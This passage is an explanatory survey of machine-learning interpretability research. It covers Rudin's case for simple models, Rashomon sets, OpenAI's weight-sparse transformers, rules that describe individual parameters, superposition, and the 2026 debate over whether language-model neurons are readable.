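Rudin concludes that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful variables such as age, neural networks often do no better than much simpler models. Rudin once helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1%. Interpretable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about them. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly,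 and the most accurate models the team found were simple.

COMPAS is an imperfect example because its opacity is at least partly due to secrecy, and the formula itself might be easy to follow. Equal accuracy may also mean that nobody can predict arrests very well from the information on record. That would not weaken Rudin's claim about this task, but it would make the case a poor guide to tasks like recognising faces, where trained networks do far better than any rules people have written.

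Rudin also argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong, since a completely faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. This is a good warning about explanations that only imitate a model's outputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS's scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. But Rudin grants that a model with a completely faithful explanation would count as interpretable, so the argument can't show that a particular network has no such explanation.

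### Many models with nearly the same score

Researchers call the collection of models that fit some data almost as well as the best one a Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. For a given kind of model, such as decision trees up to a certain size, a model belongs to the set if

its loss ≤ lowest loss of any model of that kind + ε,

where ε is a small allowance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that kind that belong to the set.

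Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. We can see why by treating the simple models as a random sample of all the models. If the Rashomon ratio is r and there are k simple models, the probability that none of them belongs to the set is

(1 − r)^k.

If 1% of all models are accurate and 1,000 models are simple, the chance that no simple model is accurate is about 0.00004. If only one in a million is accurate, that chance is 0.999. These figures treat the simple models as a random sample, which they are not, so a large share of accurate models makes an accurate simple model likely but does not guarantee one.

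Measuring the ratio or searching for the best simple model is often impractical, so Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard methods first. If they all score about the same on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a simple model may be worthwhile. In their experiments, when the set was large, most methods scored alike and accurate simple models existed. Similar scores are only a hint, though, because several methods can miss the same pattern.

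*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that the ratio tends to be larger for simpler kinds of model, and illustrates this with decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets. Adding questions about irrelevant variables can turn a good small tree into many bad larger ones, but it seldom turns a bad small tree into a good one. If chance decides many of the outcomes, as it may with arrests, the extra detail in a complicated model mostly fits noise.

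The case for readable models is strongest when the data is a table of variables that already mean something. In a photograph the variables are single pixels, and much of an image network's computation turns them into more meaningful ones. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, but thinks engineers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Nobody has a rule list that predicts text nearly as well as a transformer.

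Image networks have many solutions with similar scores, as D'Amour and colleagues showed by training fifty copies. But all fifty were ordinary networks of the same design. Different parameters can also implement the same solution, as in the six-parameter network. So we can't tell from the number of good settings whether any of them is readable.

If many solutions fit the data, something else in the training must determine which one the network learns, whether opaque or readable. For example, Zhong and colleagues made a small transformer more likely to learn the clock algorithm than the pizza algorithm by strengthening its attention. Opaque solutions may greatly outnumber readable ones, and if so, ordinary training will nearly always produce an opaque network. To find out whether a readable solution was available, researchers have to change the training to favour readable solutions.

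### Training with most parameters at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A neuron in an ordinary transformer has connections to thousands of others, so tracing what affects it is hard. The researchers forced most of these connections to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest parameters in each table and set the rest to zero. They began with ordinary, dense tables and gradually raised the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

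They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

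One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or other single entries in the model's lists of numbers) and nine connections. It relies mainly on two neurons in the first layer. The first is positive for both kinds of opening mark, while the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

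Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

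Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the whole model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method. The researchers could also make the sparse model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. A description that predicts unexpected failures is much better evidence of understanding than one that only fits the cases used to find it.

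These more readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because training still calculates a slope for every parameter, including those at zero. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size makes it worse at predicting code. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both its predictions and its readability. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they do not expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

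For these small tasks, much of the dense model's opacity came from the way it was trained, but the result may not extend to harder tasks. Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. In circuits for more complicated tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several nodes. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

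They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment with line endings had a weaker effect. If bridges work for larger models, people could keep using an efficient dense model and study a readable counterpart, though they would have to show that both compute their answers in the same way.

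### Describing single parameters

Small circuits may still contain parameters we can't interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for parameters that matter in places a short rule can describe. They set one parameter to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places.

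To test a rule, they restored the parameter only where the rule applied. Suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the parameter. If restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the parameter's effect. Restoring it everywhere else should then achieve very little. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the remaining places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text. The researchers repeated the test on fresh text, with these results:

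| Model | Nonzero parameters with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

One parameter in the sparse story model mattered around words like "called" and "shouted". The sparse models clearly did better, but most of their nonzero parameters also failed the test. Some of these failures hardly matter because the parameters have so little effect. Among the parameters with large effects, about a quarter passed. The rules also describe only when a parameter matters, not what it contributes.

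Drori's sparse story model combines a sparse core with a dense output stage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this design reduces ability less than making the whole model sparse.

### More features than neurons

Gao and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks are hard to read because of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if a layer has more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron. Some neurons must then respond to several features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

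Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. The network can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature back, we score the activations against its direction, as Schut and colleagues did with chess concepts. If only A is present, A scores 1 and B and C each score −0.5. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only A, which is correct. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), so A and B each score 0.5 and C scores −1. We can still tell which two are present, but each appears at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and we can't recover any of them.

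Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number of neurons a layer needs also depends on how we read the features back. If we use a single fixed calculation like the one above, doubling the number of features present roughly quadruples the number of neurons needed to recover every combination. The number of neurons only doubles if we use a more elaborate search for the few features that best explain the activations.

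If networks store features this way, looking at neurons one at a time will be confusing even when every feature is simple. Anthropic (2023) reported that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers therefore trained second networks, like the substitute network behind attribution graphs, to separate the features. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and the second networks can find interpretable features even without superposition.

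### Were ordinary networks tangled?

Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors, came to think that much of the evidence for superposition was mistaken. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that most neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B are understandable. Neurons in such models can output negative as well as positive numbers, so Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs as two separate units. About 90% of these units had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

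The essay's most direct evidence on whether the task causes the opacity comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. If that judgement is right, classifying these photographs never required a last layer that is hard to interpret. The improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, not to make the network readable.

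Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In smaller networks, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, we would expect the smaller networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron instead.

Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have started with one and added others related to it. A neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

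Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and makes "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The meaning of a neuron's output also stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

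Earlier in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of features from a second network. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject.

Neurons can also be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

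### How far the new measurements go

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the figure changes with how many weak activations we include. An interpreter can make almost any collection of inputs look related by widening the description, so predictions on new text are a better test.

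Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made such predictions for another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given only a description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because even a vague description of a *Titanic* neuron would exclude most random passages. In a harder test, the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated activations undid 73% of the reparable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

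The choice of texts may matter too. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense, unfamiliar patterns and prompts designed to make a model misbehave. A description that works on ordinary text might fail in the unusual situations where people most need it.

Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, where the need to save space is greatest, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too many errors. If so, neurons could be readable even if the communication between them is tangled. Readable neurons can also depend on unreadable parameters. A neuron may have one clear job even though thousands of small parameters jointly determine when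 it is active, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe very few individual parameters in dense models.

Another objection concerns how many neurons a model uses. Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. But they didn't switch off any activations in one group, which handles every token. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that counting that group's neurons raises the share kept from about 8% to 18%.

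inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
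| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if each neuron in the largest Gemma model had a one-line description, reading the descriptions for a single token at one per second would take more than three days. A network's size can therefore keep it opaque even after its parts become readable. People would have to understand the neurons in groups, as they do the parts of an aircraft, and short descriptions of single neurons do not guarantee short descriptions of the groups.
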